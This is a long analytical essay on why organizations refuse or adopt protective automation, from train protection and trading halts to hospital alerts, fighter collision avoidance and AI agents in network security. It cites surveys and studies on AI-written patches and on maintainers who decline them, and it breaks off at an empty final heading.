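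A disaster that happens once in 25 years on average will be missing from two-thirds of ten-year accident records. Train protection equipment will look nearly worthless if an analyst relies on a record without such a disaster, and too good if the record happens to include one. In *Evaluating train protection systems*, which grew out of work for the joint inquiry by Cullen and Uff, Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004) argued against reducing such an uncertain future to a single expected figure. They used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out the future many times with randomly drawn accidents and costs. On one route west of London, full protection was worth more than it cost in over half of the runs, although it was not worth its cost under the traditional method.

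A simulation shows the range of possible results, which helps someone decide whether to accept a risk, but it doesn't by itself raise the average benefit. The cost of safety equipment is fairly predictable, while its benefits are usually small and occasionally huge, so the average result tends to be better than the typical one. If more than half of the runs were positive, the average was probably positive too. The disagreement with the traditional method therefore probably came at least partly from the inputs, such as the value the researchers gave to a life. They had also chosen a route in an area that had recently had two disasters, so the result supports fitting full protection on that route more than fitting it everywhere.

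The American analysis did include rare disasters. The regulator added several high-profile accidents that were missing from its database, and these made up 41 percent of the estimated safety benefits, according to Ellig and Horney. For the benefits to match the costs, those accidents would have had to be about 50 times as frequent or as costly as the regulator assumed. Even someone who considers 25 deaths in one accident much worse than 25 separate deaths would struggle to justify a factor of 50.

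Costs and benefits were closer in Britain. Full protection would have cost several times as much per death prevented as the industry normally paid, so giving extra weight to disasters could have changed the decision. Some extra weight is justified because a major crash can close a line for weeks and frighten passengers into driving, which is more dangerous. Analysts should count these effects as part of L. It is harder to justify a further premium just because many people died at once, since the same money might save people who die one at a time at level crossings.

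The objection about learning is stronger in the American case. When the regulator studied positive train control in 2004, no railroad had made large-scale use of a system that worked across several companies' tracks. The regulator could not measure how well such a system would work, so it asked a contractor to estimate the cost of two hypothetical designs and assumed they would prevent 85 and 98 percent of the relevant accidents. The business gains were also uncertain until a freight railroad tried the system. The regulator later estimated that business and social gains could be worth $6.3 billion to $14.1 billion over 20 years. At those values, the system could have covered its costs within 20 to 25 years.

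A decision about a $10 billion system therefore depended on quantities that nobody could know without building part of it. Suppose a $100 million trial had a one in ten chance of revealing how to cut the system's cost by a fifth. Its expected saving would be $200 million, twice its price, even if it prevented no accidents. Burlington Northern's early tests had some value of this kind, since BNSF later credited them for its faster progress. But the value of learning supports only a large trial on a busy line, because after the first few thousand miles, each additional mile yields much less information and costs about as much.

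### When refusal was right

Both governments had good reason, given the evidence at the time, not to require full protection on every line. Britain handled its refusal better because its industry developed a cheaper system that was worth the cost even at the values ordinarily placed on a life. American railroads had a weaker excuse for doing so little on their busiest passenger lines, where p and L were both highest. An average for the whole network is little help in deciding whether a particular line should have protection.

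An exchange was also right to refuse when it would have had to halt trading alone, because the selling would have moved to another market. That was a reason to coordinate the halts, and after 1987 it no longer justified having none. Hospitals would have been right to turn off many of their allergy warnings, but not the kidney warnings. A security team is right to require approval for isolating a critical server, where d is enormous, but it has a weaker case for requiring approval to isolate one laptop.

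The worst refusals came when protection was cheap and the possible loss was huge. Knight already used automatic limits in one of its trading groups, so the cost of adding them to its router, C, was small. Great Western had already paid for most of its train protection and had been warned about the risk. Neither company needed a precise estimate of p, the probability of a loss, to see that it should have the protection switched on.

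Many organizations have never made the comparison. The owner of an email domain can collect DMARC reports for a few weeks, count the legitimate messages that "reject" would have blocked, and use that count to estimate u. Many owners have never requested the reports, so they have no count and will not get one by waiting longer.

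## What changes an organization's mind?

Even if a device's benefits outweigh its costs, that alone won't persuade an organization that has never compared them. In the four histories, organizations usually changed course because someone ordered or paid them to, altered the product, or gave them a bad fright. Often several of these happened within a few years. The table lists seven levers that can move an organization from refusal to acceptance.

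| Lever | Where it worked | Where it failed | First working system to general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing event | Market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash | American train protection after Darien in 1969 | 71 years, from a cotton price limit in 1917 to 1988 |
| Mandate with a deadline | Positive train control; "reject" policies for US agencies' email | American train control in the 1920s | About 30 years for trains, 7 for email |
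| Payment | Drug alerts in American hospitals | Getting doctors to heed the alerts | About 40 years |
| Liability | None of the four; a court held a tug owner liable in 1932 | American railroads, which paid accident claims for decades | No clear case |
| Vendor default | Automatic Windows updates at home | Defender's old default, which left actions waiting for approval | About 15 years |
| Cheaper partial version | TPWS on British railways | American train stops that a driver could cancel | About 8 years |
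| Alert-only trial before enforcement | DMARC in US agencies | Private domains that stayed at "none" | 7 years for the agencies |

Adoption times depend heavily on the starting date chosen. American railroads had automatic stops in service before 1922, so counting from then would lengthen a 30-year adoption time to about a century. It is also hard to attribute a result to one cause, since British railways had two disasters, a mandate and a cheaper device within about five years.

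### Does disaster drive adoption?

Political scientists have a more careful version of the common claim that organizations ignore a known danger until it kills someone, and then act. John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 in a theory of how problems reach a government's agenda. In his account, a government is likely to act when a recognized problem, a worked-out policy and a favorable political mood coincide. A focusing event such as a disaster can open a short period in which advocates bring the three together.

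In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied this process in earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a "potential" focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of future harm. The harm must be concentrated in one place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time (quoted in full in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

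Birkland later decided that this account was too mechanical. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues that a disaster can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but doesn't guarantee change, which also depends on ideas already in circulation. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to a new law on oil pollution the next year. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a weaker case than most people think. Political support for the industry had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident that many Americans believe ended the building of nuclear plants.

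Disasters also don't reliably draw attention to their own causes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed a broad law on policing and surveillance that included many measures its supporters had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress passed harsher penalties and funded school security, both of which were within its powers.

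The railway record is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that accidents change organizations' minds. The Darien collision killed four people and injured 45, but the United States did not mandate automatic protection until 39 years later. According to Ellig and Horney, the National Transportation Safety Board told the regulator in 1987 that automatic protection could have prevented most of the 50 major collisions the Board had investigated since 1967. Those collisions, at least 26 of them, had not led to an order.

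A law may also follow an accident by chance. The NTSB's list of 154 preventable accidents runs from Darien in 1969 to Carey, Ohio, in 2019, or about three a year. If they had occurred at random, a law passed on any given day would have had roughly a 95 percent chance of following one of them within a year. Chatsworth is better evidence that an accident led to a law, because it was one of the deadliest on the list and the President signed the law within weeks, although a bill was already before Congress.

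The British government ordered train protection before the worst of the crashes that it could have prevented. The government presented the regulations to Parliament on August 10, 1999, with an assessment of what the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) would cost and achieve, according to Hansard (2000), the official parliamentary record. After the Ladbroke Grove crash that October, ministers first asked the engineer Sir David Davies for another study of train protection.

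I would not conclude from this that disasters are unimportant.

Two disasters close together can look like a trend, as the Southall and Ladbroke Grove rail crashes did when they happened on the same line within about two years. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single disasters seldom lead to new policy and that repeated experience of a problem does so more often.

### What a disaster needs

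A disaster seems to lead to working protection when there is already a device that works, a known price and a body with the power to require it. After the 1987 crash, exchanges could write a trading halt into their rules for almost nothing and regulators could press them to do it, and they had one within a year. When the Ladbroke Grove crash happened, Britain already had TPWS and an official estimate of its costs, and regulations were before Parliament.

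After Darien, the NTSB could only make recommendations, and it asked only for a study. Congress had the power to order positive train control and did so within weeks of Chatsworth. But the system was unfinished and its price kept rising, and the equipment wasn't working until twelve years after the disaster.

These conditions are not always enough. Canada has a proven device, American cost figures and a government department that can require the device, but it has no mandate. One reason may be that the near-collision in Burlington, Ontario, killed nobody.

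A disaster can also draw money to the wrong problem. Kingdon noted that a plane crash gets more attention than car accidents that kill more people one or two at a time. Deaths at level crossings likewise get less attention than train collisions. Ellig and Horney found that the costs or benefits of positive train control came up at six congressional hearings between the Graniteville accident and the 2008 law, but Congress never analyzed the alternatives. The head of the rail regulator testified that human factors caused 38 percent of train accidents. An NTSB official gave a figure of 91 percent, but only for collisions between trains. Ellig and Horney suspect that members expected too much of the equipment because of the larger figure.

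### Orders and payments

A mandate works on organizations that would never choose the automation themselves, but its details have to be right. The order on federal email specified an exact setting, and anyone outside an agency could check whether it had adopted that setting. The train control orders of the 1920s required railroads to install equipment, but the Interstate Commerce Commission could not make them maintain the signals that the equipment depended on.

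Mandates can also force organizations to buy something that isn't worth its price. Ellig and Horney report that legislation required 49 percent of the major prescriptive regulations that US agencies issued from 2008 to 2013. An agency could not drop such a rule even if its own analysis found no need for it. Before Congress passed the positive train control law, the regulator had not studied installing the system more slowly or on a smaller network, and the railroads and Congress later fought over both issues.

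Payment suits a different problem, where the device is worthwhile for society but not for the buyer. The medium-sized railway in the earlier example would pay $4 million a year for equipment that saved it only $2.4 million, while the public gained another $5.6 million. A subsidy of slightly more than $1.6 million a year would change the railway's decision and leave the public about $4 million better off. The American payments for hospital records worked roughly like this. But a government can pay only for what it can verify, and it can verify much more easily that a hospital has switched on its drug alerts than that its doctors read them.

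### The tug owner's liability

A court can change the same railway's decision without spending public money by making the railway pay for more than half of the harm instead of 30 percent. The ruling on the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* is the best-known case of a court using liability this way, though people often describe it as requiring a device that hardly anyone in the trade carried.

The trial judge in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, Coxe, cited a tug master's testimony that 90 percent of coastal tugs had radios, and called their use almost universal. Many of the sets belonged to the masters. Coxe held that the owner had a duty to supply working radios because their use was so common. On appeal, Learned Hand looked at what owners supplied, found that only one line provided radios, and held that the duty existed anyway. Both judges ruled against the tug owner, but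 only Hand's reasoning allows a court to find a whole trade negligent.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand put the test into a formula: an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. This is close to the cost model for enforcing automation, but it has no term for unneeded interventions, which were not a risk with radios because a radio cannot stop a tug.

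Courts have seldom followed Hand's example, partly because judges usually defer to common practice. Hand himself wrote in the Second Circuit's opinion that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence". American courts have deferred to custom especially in medicine, so a hospital without decision support faced little risk of liability while other hospitals also lacked it. In 1974 Washington State's Supreme Court did hold two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a cheap glaucoma test that the profession reserved for older people. The state legislature tried to reverse the rule the next year, and few other courts adopted it.

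Someone suing over a missing alert or automatic brake will also rarely have as close a comparison as the tug case offered. Four similar tows had left Virginia the same afternoon and taken shelter, and three of their masters testified about why. Coxe concluded that none of them would have stopped without the radio reports. The masters of both tugs that went on said they would probably or certainly have sheltered if they had heard the forecasts.

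Legislation can limit liability as well. US law capped the total that passengers could recover from a single rail accident at $200 million, and the victims of the Chatsworth crash had to share that amount. Federal safety rules can also block claims under state law. A company that installs automation may face a lawsuit when the system acts wrongly, so liability can discourage adoption too. Of the seven levers, liability has the weakest record in these histories, perhaps because it works only when so many conditions are met.

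### Defaults and cheaper versions

A supplier that changes a default can move thousands of customers at once, including those who never looked at the setting. This works only if the supplier can alter the product after selling it. Microsoft could do that with Windows, but the makers of train stops in 1922 could not. Defaults can also do harm. In many hospitals, trivial drug warnings come from the supplier's database, and the hospital has to take responsibility for each one it turns off.

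A cheaper version can win over an organization that has rejected the full one for good reasons, as TPWS did in Britain. But it also makes the full version harder to justify later. Once TPWS delivers 70 percent of the benefit, full protection can add only the other 30 percent. If the total cost of full protection stayed the same, each additional death prevented would cost about £47 million instead of about £14 million. This helps explain why most of the British network still relies on TPWS. TPWS was still the right purchase, because the alternative at the time was to wait with much less protection.

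The permissive feature of 1924, which let an alert driver cancel the braking, was a worse compromise. Partial automation is more useful when it leaves out low-danger places or situations than when it lets the operator switch it off in dangerous ones.

### Trials with an end date

An organization that fears unneeded interventions can first run the automation in alert-only mode and record what it would have done. Staff then check those cases, fix the causes of any mistakes and let the automation act, ideally starting where an error would do little harm. This trial can resolve a dispute about false alarms fairly quickly. If staff check 300 blocks the automation would have made and find that all were correct, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such blocks would be mistaken, as long as conditions stay the same.

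A trial provides much less evidence about rare disasters. If a railway expects one serious accident in 20 years, a one-year trial has only about a 5 percent chance of including one. The railway will learn how often the equipment stops trains unnecessarily, but its estimate of the lives saved will still depend on old accident records and engineering tests.

Trials also fail to lead to adoption when nobody has agreed what happens next. Burlington Northern's tests of train control succeeded and British Rail's pilot schemes ran for years, but neither led to general use. Federal agencies had a deadline to start monitoring their email and a later one to reject forged messages, while many private domain owners set no deadline and are still only monitoring.

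Stock exchanges used a different kind of trial. In 1988 they proposed a rule for halting trading that would last one year but be enforced from the start. Enforcing it made sense because an exchange can't learn how traders respond to a halt without halting trading. The end date gave opponents a chance to remove the rule if it went badly.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide a test of these conclusions outside the four histories. Pilots can crash a working aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or are concentrating on a target. Between 1979 and the early 2010s, the US Air Force lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives this way, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

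The F-16 already had a system that warned the pilot to pull up. According to the pilots' website Fighter Sweep, the warnings often came late and were sometimes false, and the system never took control. A warning is also useless to an unconscious pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. The pilot can override it.

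Engineers required that the system not get in the pilot's way. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, lists among the design rules that the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise happen. Automatic action makes this easier. A warning must leave the pilot time to hear it, understand it and react, and at 450 knots the aircraft travels about 460 meters during a two-second reaction. A computer reacts almost instantly, so it can wait until a competent pilot would nearly always have pulled up already. In this case enforcing mode can cause fewer unneeded interruptions than alert-only mode, though cautious organizations usually expect the opposite.

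Adoption was still slow. In the late 1990s, a team flew 49 test flights with more than 556 maneuvers, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides, according to GPS Daily. The tests were partly meant to find out whether the system might hinder pilots on normal missions. The next phase began only in the late 2000s, and the Air Force started fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Within four months, it had saved two pilots' lives, the program's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

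Expected savings were the deciding argument for Auto-GCAS, according to FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS*. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that, before installation, the Air Force projected the system would save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the fleet's remaining life. No single disaster explains the change, because these pilots mostly died one at a time. Liability doesn't explain it either, since American service members generally cannot sue the government over deaths and injuries in service.

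The results have been close to that forecast. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli branch of the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, has since put the count at 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory and the company both helped develop the system, so they have an interest in a high count. But a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would very probably have crashed, so these rescues are easier to verify than most prevented accidents. At the resulting rate of about one aircraft a year, the Air Force lost roughly 16 F-16s that the system could have saved in the 16 years between the 1998 tests and installation, although it could not have equipped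 the fleet immediately.

Split incentives don't easily explain the delay. The Air Force owned the aircraft, employed the pilots and paid for nearly all of the losses, so it had a strong financial reason to act. Unfinished technology, older flight computers and worry about interference probably all contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

Other air forces have taken even longer. Israel is only now buying the system for its F-16s, in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, NEWSru.co.il reports. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work on the system. The Americans released new flight software for joint testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The crash fits Birkland's revised theory well, since it added urgency to an existing project.

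### Adoption and use

Most of the ways to change an organization's mind get automation installed, but several do little to keep it working. Great Western had train protection on board at Southall, but it was not in use, and American hospitals had drug alerts that doctors dismissed. An organization's purchases can therefore look excellent while giving the public little protection.

The difference can be large enough to reverse a cost-benefit result. Suppose the railway in the earlier example buys equipment that would stop 80 percent of dangers, but it is switched on for only 90 percent of journeys and drivers wrongly cancel half of its necessary interventions. The equipment then stops 36 percent of dangers, and its yearly benefit falls from $8 million to $3.6 million, below its yearly cost of about $4 million. A regulator that counts only equipped trains would miss this.

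Users' opinions are an imperfect guide too. Khairat and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of whether clinicians accepted decision support, and none examined how acceptance related to patient safety. In one earlier study they describe, doctors rated a referral program more on its potential merits than on their experience of using it. A hospital that surveys its doctors before installation may therefore get a favorable answer and still find the software unused a year later. Khairat and colleagues also describe "reactance", in which people resist advice because they feel it threatens their freedom to choose. An order from management to use the software could easily increase this resistance.

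Auto GCAS avoids much of this problem because pilots don't have to do anything for it in normal flight. A doctor interrupted by software 50 times a day has to decide each time whether the interruption is worth attention.

### The trouble with famous cases

These conclusions rest on four histories and one additional case, mostly from the United States and Britain. These cases are well documented because they involved disasters, large sums of money or long political fights. Quiet decisions to buy a device that worked, or to reject one that didn't, leave far fewer records.

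Most of these cases also ended with organizations adopting the automation, at least in part. Suppose that organizations refused 100 protective devices, 30 of which should have been adopted. If historians wrote about 15 of the 100, and 14 of those were among the 30, a reader would conclude that refusal was wrong 93 percent of the time, when the true figure was 30 percent. Nobody has counted the systems that organizations were right to refuse, so the real proportion is unknown. China's 2016 circuit breaker and the first Epic sepsis model show that some automation should be turned off or replaced, but they are known only because someone installed them.

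The same bias affects the evidence on the levers. People are more likely to remember a crash that led to a mandate than one that changed nothing. The NTSB's list is valuable because it includes both. No comparable list exists for subsidies, defaults or trials, so they probably fail more often than the table suggests.

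## Will organizations let AI agents defend their networks?

Security teams already give much of their work to AI agents, AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. These agents sort alerts, search code for flaws, write patches and disconnect hacked machines from the network. As of late 2026, most teams take advice from AI, but few let it act with very little oversight. That caution seems justified for actions that could stop a business from operating. The bigger weakness is that many teams don't measure how often the advice is wrong.

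### Predictions from the four histories

The histories suggest that organizations will take advice from agents before they let them act. Hospitals installed thousands of drug alerts but few hard stops that block an order, and companies set intrusion prevention systems to detect attacks without blocking them. Almost anyone would expect this pattern, so the prediction is easy to get right.

A more demanding prediction is that organizations will let agents take reversible actions before irreversible ones. In the earlier example of a security tool, cutting the cost of a mistaken block from $100 to $10 made enforcing mode worthwhile. A team can reconnect a laptop within minutes but can't easily recover a server that fails to restart after a bad patch.

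Defaults should also lead more organizations to adopt automatic response than arguments do, as they did with Windows updates. Insurers might have a similar effect if they charged more to cover companies without automatic response, because those companies would then pay for part of their risk in advance. The four histories include no example of insurers doing this, so the prediction is based only on the cost model.

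An outage caused by a defender's own tool will probably change how suppliers release and restrict their agents more than it changes whether customers use them. American exchanges and most of CrowdStrike's customers kept their automation after it went wrong.

### What agents do without approval

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, showed that AI can do much of the technical work alone. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, describes fully autonomous systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs. According to DARPA, in the final round in August 2025 the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them. But a team with a bad patch would only lose points, because no business depended on those copies of the programs.

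Companies that use such systems on their own products usually keep a person involved in changing working software. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes this process for the Chrome browser. When someone reports a possible flaw, software discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the problem, rates its severity and sends it to the right developer. This used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes or more per report. For most flaws, one agent then drafts several fixes, another picks the best and criticizes it, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result.

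Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Much of that increase came from AI finding more flaws. Google did not say how many fixes broke something else, which a cautious company would most want to know.

| Task | What the software does without approval | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting flaw reports for Chrome | Rejects, reproduces, rates and assigns them | Change a rating they think is wrong |
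| Fixing flaws in Chrome | Drafts and tests a patch | Review the patch |
| Removing malware with Microsoft Defender | Removes or contains it | Undo mistakes afterward |

Defender's automatic removal is older than today's AI agents, and there is little published evidence on how well newer agents contain real intrusions. Jason Robbins of the automation vendor Swimlane says in the company's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) that teams succeed when they first let AI close false alarms and low-severity alerts. He agrees with customers who don't want AI to close their chief executive's account.

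A team can safely leave an action to an agent only if mistakes are noticeable as well as reversible. Closed alerts can always be reopened, but nobody reopens one without a reason to doubt the decision. When an agent wrongly isolates an accountant's laptop, the accountant complains within minutes, but when it wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, nobody notices until the damage appears. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and staff check 300 of them without finding a mistake. The true error rate could still be almost 1 percent, which could mean nearly ten missed attacks a day.

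### The three SANS figures

According to the SANS Institute's 2026 surveys, 79 percent of security teams use AI tools, 36 percent have built them into a defined workflow, and 39 percent have automated incident response. These figures come from two surveys of different people, so they don't represent successive steps toward automation.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations. Thirty-six percent said AI was a defined part of their operations, and another 43 percent said they used it even though it wasn't a defined part, for a total of 79 percent. The rest said their organization prohibited the tools or that they didn't know. SANS (2026) presents the 79 percent as a share of security operations centers, but it is a share of individual respondents, some of whom may have the same employer.

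*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 people whose organizations all used AI or planned to, and 39 percent of them listed automated incident response among their uses of AI. An agent that isolates a laptop by itself would fit that description, but so might one that collects evidence and waits for approval.

Other answers in Bromiley's survey reveal more about approval. Only 7 percent described their AI as fully autonomous, meaning it operated with very little oversight. Respondents also said which decisions they would trust AI to make without a person.

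| Decision | Share confident in AI without human involvement |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Ranking flaws by priority | 40% |
| Responding to incidents | 37% |
| Sorting alerts | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |

These answers only loosely fit the prediction about advice and action. Respondents trusted AI most with classification, but they trusted it as much to respond to an incident as to sort alerts. They may have had small, reversible responses in mind. They also trusted AI more to respond to a threat than to confirm that the threat exists, which is odd, so some respondents probably didn't think of these as steps in one process.

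Swimlane's guide claims that only 37 percent of respondents trust AI. Swimlane got this number by subtracting from 100 the 63 percent who reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. The result doesn't measure trust, since people can rely on a tool whose faults they know.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents using AI in their security strategy rose from 50 to 78 percent, and the share reporting significant shortcomings rose from 45 to 63 percent. Most of these organizations seem to have kept using AI despite its shortcomings, unlike many participants in the algorithm aversion experiments. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the survey left out organizations that had tried AI and given up on it.

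### Defaults and insurers

In Crowley's survey, 38 percent of security teams used vendors' AI products without customizing them. Vendors therefore have much influence over which actions need approval, as Microsoft showed with Defender.

Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free bug-finding service for open-source software, would attach AI-written patches to some of its reports. Projects written in C or C++ that already use the service receive the patches by default but can opt out. Google tests each patch, and its engineers also review it during the trial period. The project's own developers still decide whether to use it.

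On Macs, Chrome now restarts by itself to install a waiting update if the user has closed all its windows. Google started with a case where an automatic restart would interrupt almost nobody, and a security team might similarly start by letting agents act on ordinary laptops. Agents will probably gain the power to act alone through many small changes like this, some of which customers may hardly notice.

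There is much less evidence about insurers. Bromiley reports that 43 percent of respondents named internal risk management as the main driver of their rules for AI, while 24 percent each named their board and regulation. Insurers weren't among the leading answers, although organizations' reasons for making rules about AI may differ from their reasons for letting it act.

### Maintainers who decline AI-written patches

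Many companies depend on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. AI has made it very easy to send them reports and patches but has done much less to help them check what arrives.

The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 suspected flaws as of November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, most without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12 percent of those. The totals are still somewhat uncertain. Anthropic lowered several in November after finding that many reported flaws duplicated others on its list, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

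In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. The security company VulnCheck later calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8 percent of 26,153 findings. That figure greatly overstates the maintainers' reluctance, because Anthropic had told them about only some 2,300 of the flaws, and they had fixed about 9 percent of those.

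Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. Companies using a Claude tool on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though that count may include minor flaws and Anthropic didn't say how many remained unpatched. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Those volunteers do work that mostly benefits strangers, a split in incentives much like the one on the railways.

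The volume of reports alone could justify some refusals. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, but some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). If each report took two hours to check, 200 reports would take one person ten weeks of full-time work.

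Several projects have responded by restricting all AI-written code, including security patches. The FreeCAD project, which makes a design program, doesn't accept raw AI output "under any circumstances", though contributors may use AI as an aid if they check the result. The maintainers of QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, decline any contribution if they know or suspect that AI helped write it. The NetBSD operating system project requires written permission first.

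*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for proposed changes that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output. It found 1,786, and the monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42 percent of the total. The true number is certainly higher, since many maintainers reject a change without labeling it.

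Maintainers typically closed these proposals within three days, usually without giving a reason. Some of the reasons they did give were concrete, such as code that didn't build, while others were just a feeling that the work looked like AI. Rejecting a proposal because of who or what wrote it resembles algorithm aversion. But a volunteer with 200 proposals to review needs a quick way to sort them, and even a rough one may help.

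Tests of patch quality also give maintainers reason to be careful. Researchers at the software company 1Password had AI models write 6,080 patches for six recent flaws. Of these patches, 26 percent fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaved, 20 percent fixed it but changed the behavior, and 54 percent failed or added a new flaw, according to noze's *Model-generated patches*. The six flaws were all complex, so AI would probably do better on routine ones. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* reports that Anthropic responded to the study by recommending testing patches by running them and keeping experts as the final reviewers.

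Maintainers accept many AI-written security patches. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed by August 2025. Maintainers had merged 52 percent and rejected 32 percent, often because the discussion had gone quiet or the patch lacked tests. An automated scanner flagged new weaknesses in 15 percent of the proposals, but scanners raise false alarms, and the researchers didn't compare the agents with human programmers. The agents were also more than a year older than today's.

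A software project that strictly bans AI-generated content may now not hear about its own flaws. The security team of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, will no longer forward flaw reports to projects that ban such content, because most reports now contain some, according to a message quoted by Rainbolt (2026). A narrower rule, such as requiring a working test with every patch, would keep out much of the bad material without the risk of missing reports.

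Companies can also supply the missing labor. In a program backed by OpenAI, engineers worked directly with maintainers, proposing 64 changes to 19 projects and submitting 51 written reports in the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). These counts don't show how many changes the projects kept.

### Faster attacks and hurried patches

Attackers have AI as well. In Bromiley's survey, 45 percent of respondents reported a confirmed AI-enabled attack in the past year and another 33 percent suspected one. Publishing a patch can help attackers, because they can study the change to find the flaw and target people who haven't installed the fix. Chrome's fixes have typically taken weeks to reach most users after appearing in its public code, and Google is now testing two security releases a week.

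Defenders also have far more patches to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). By then, researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026, but attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363 of them, or 1.4 percent.

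This low share matters when a company decides how quickly to patch. Suppose a company receives 1,000 patches and can either install them immediately or test them for ten days first. Without testing, one patch in 500 causes a $1 million outage, so the expected loss is $2 million. Attackers will exploit 14 of the flaws, and each of those flaws has a 5 percent chance of leading to a $2 million break-in during the ten days. The expected loss from waiting is therefore $1.4 million, so the company should test first.

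If AI helps attackers move faster and the 5 percent rises to 10, waiting costs $2.8 million and the company should install everything immediately. The company would do better still if an agent could pick out the 100 patches for the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit. If those patches fixed 12 of the 14 dangerous flaws, installing them early would risk $200,000 in outages and prevent $1.2 million in break-ins, even at the 5 percent attack rate. So an agent that ranks flaws well may be worth more than one that installs patches quickly.

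In November 2026, a series of outages made the harm from hurried changes a public issue. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that failures had disrupted Microsoft's email and office services, payments at JPMorgan Chase and several Apple services within about a week. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.

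Officials linked at least some of the trouble to patching. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations rushed to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including a network at the National Security Agency, had not come back up after this patching. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said companies' patching was causing short-term disruption.

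The evidence for a wider link is weak. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer and said AI agents were not the cause. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected. Nobody has publicly blamed an AI agent that was defending a network, so the outages support testing patches more than they support keeping agents in alert-only mode.

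SANS had published both surveys by July, so they also can't be used to test whether outages set adoption back. A company that reacts to an outage by slowing all its patches could make itself less safe. It would do better to release them in stages and have AI write and run more of the tests, as Google does for Chrome.

### Agents that left their tests

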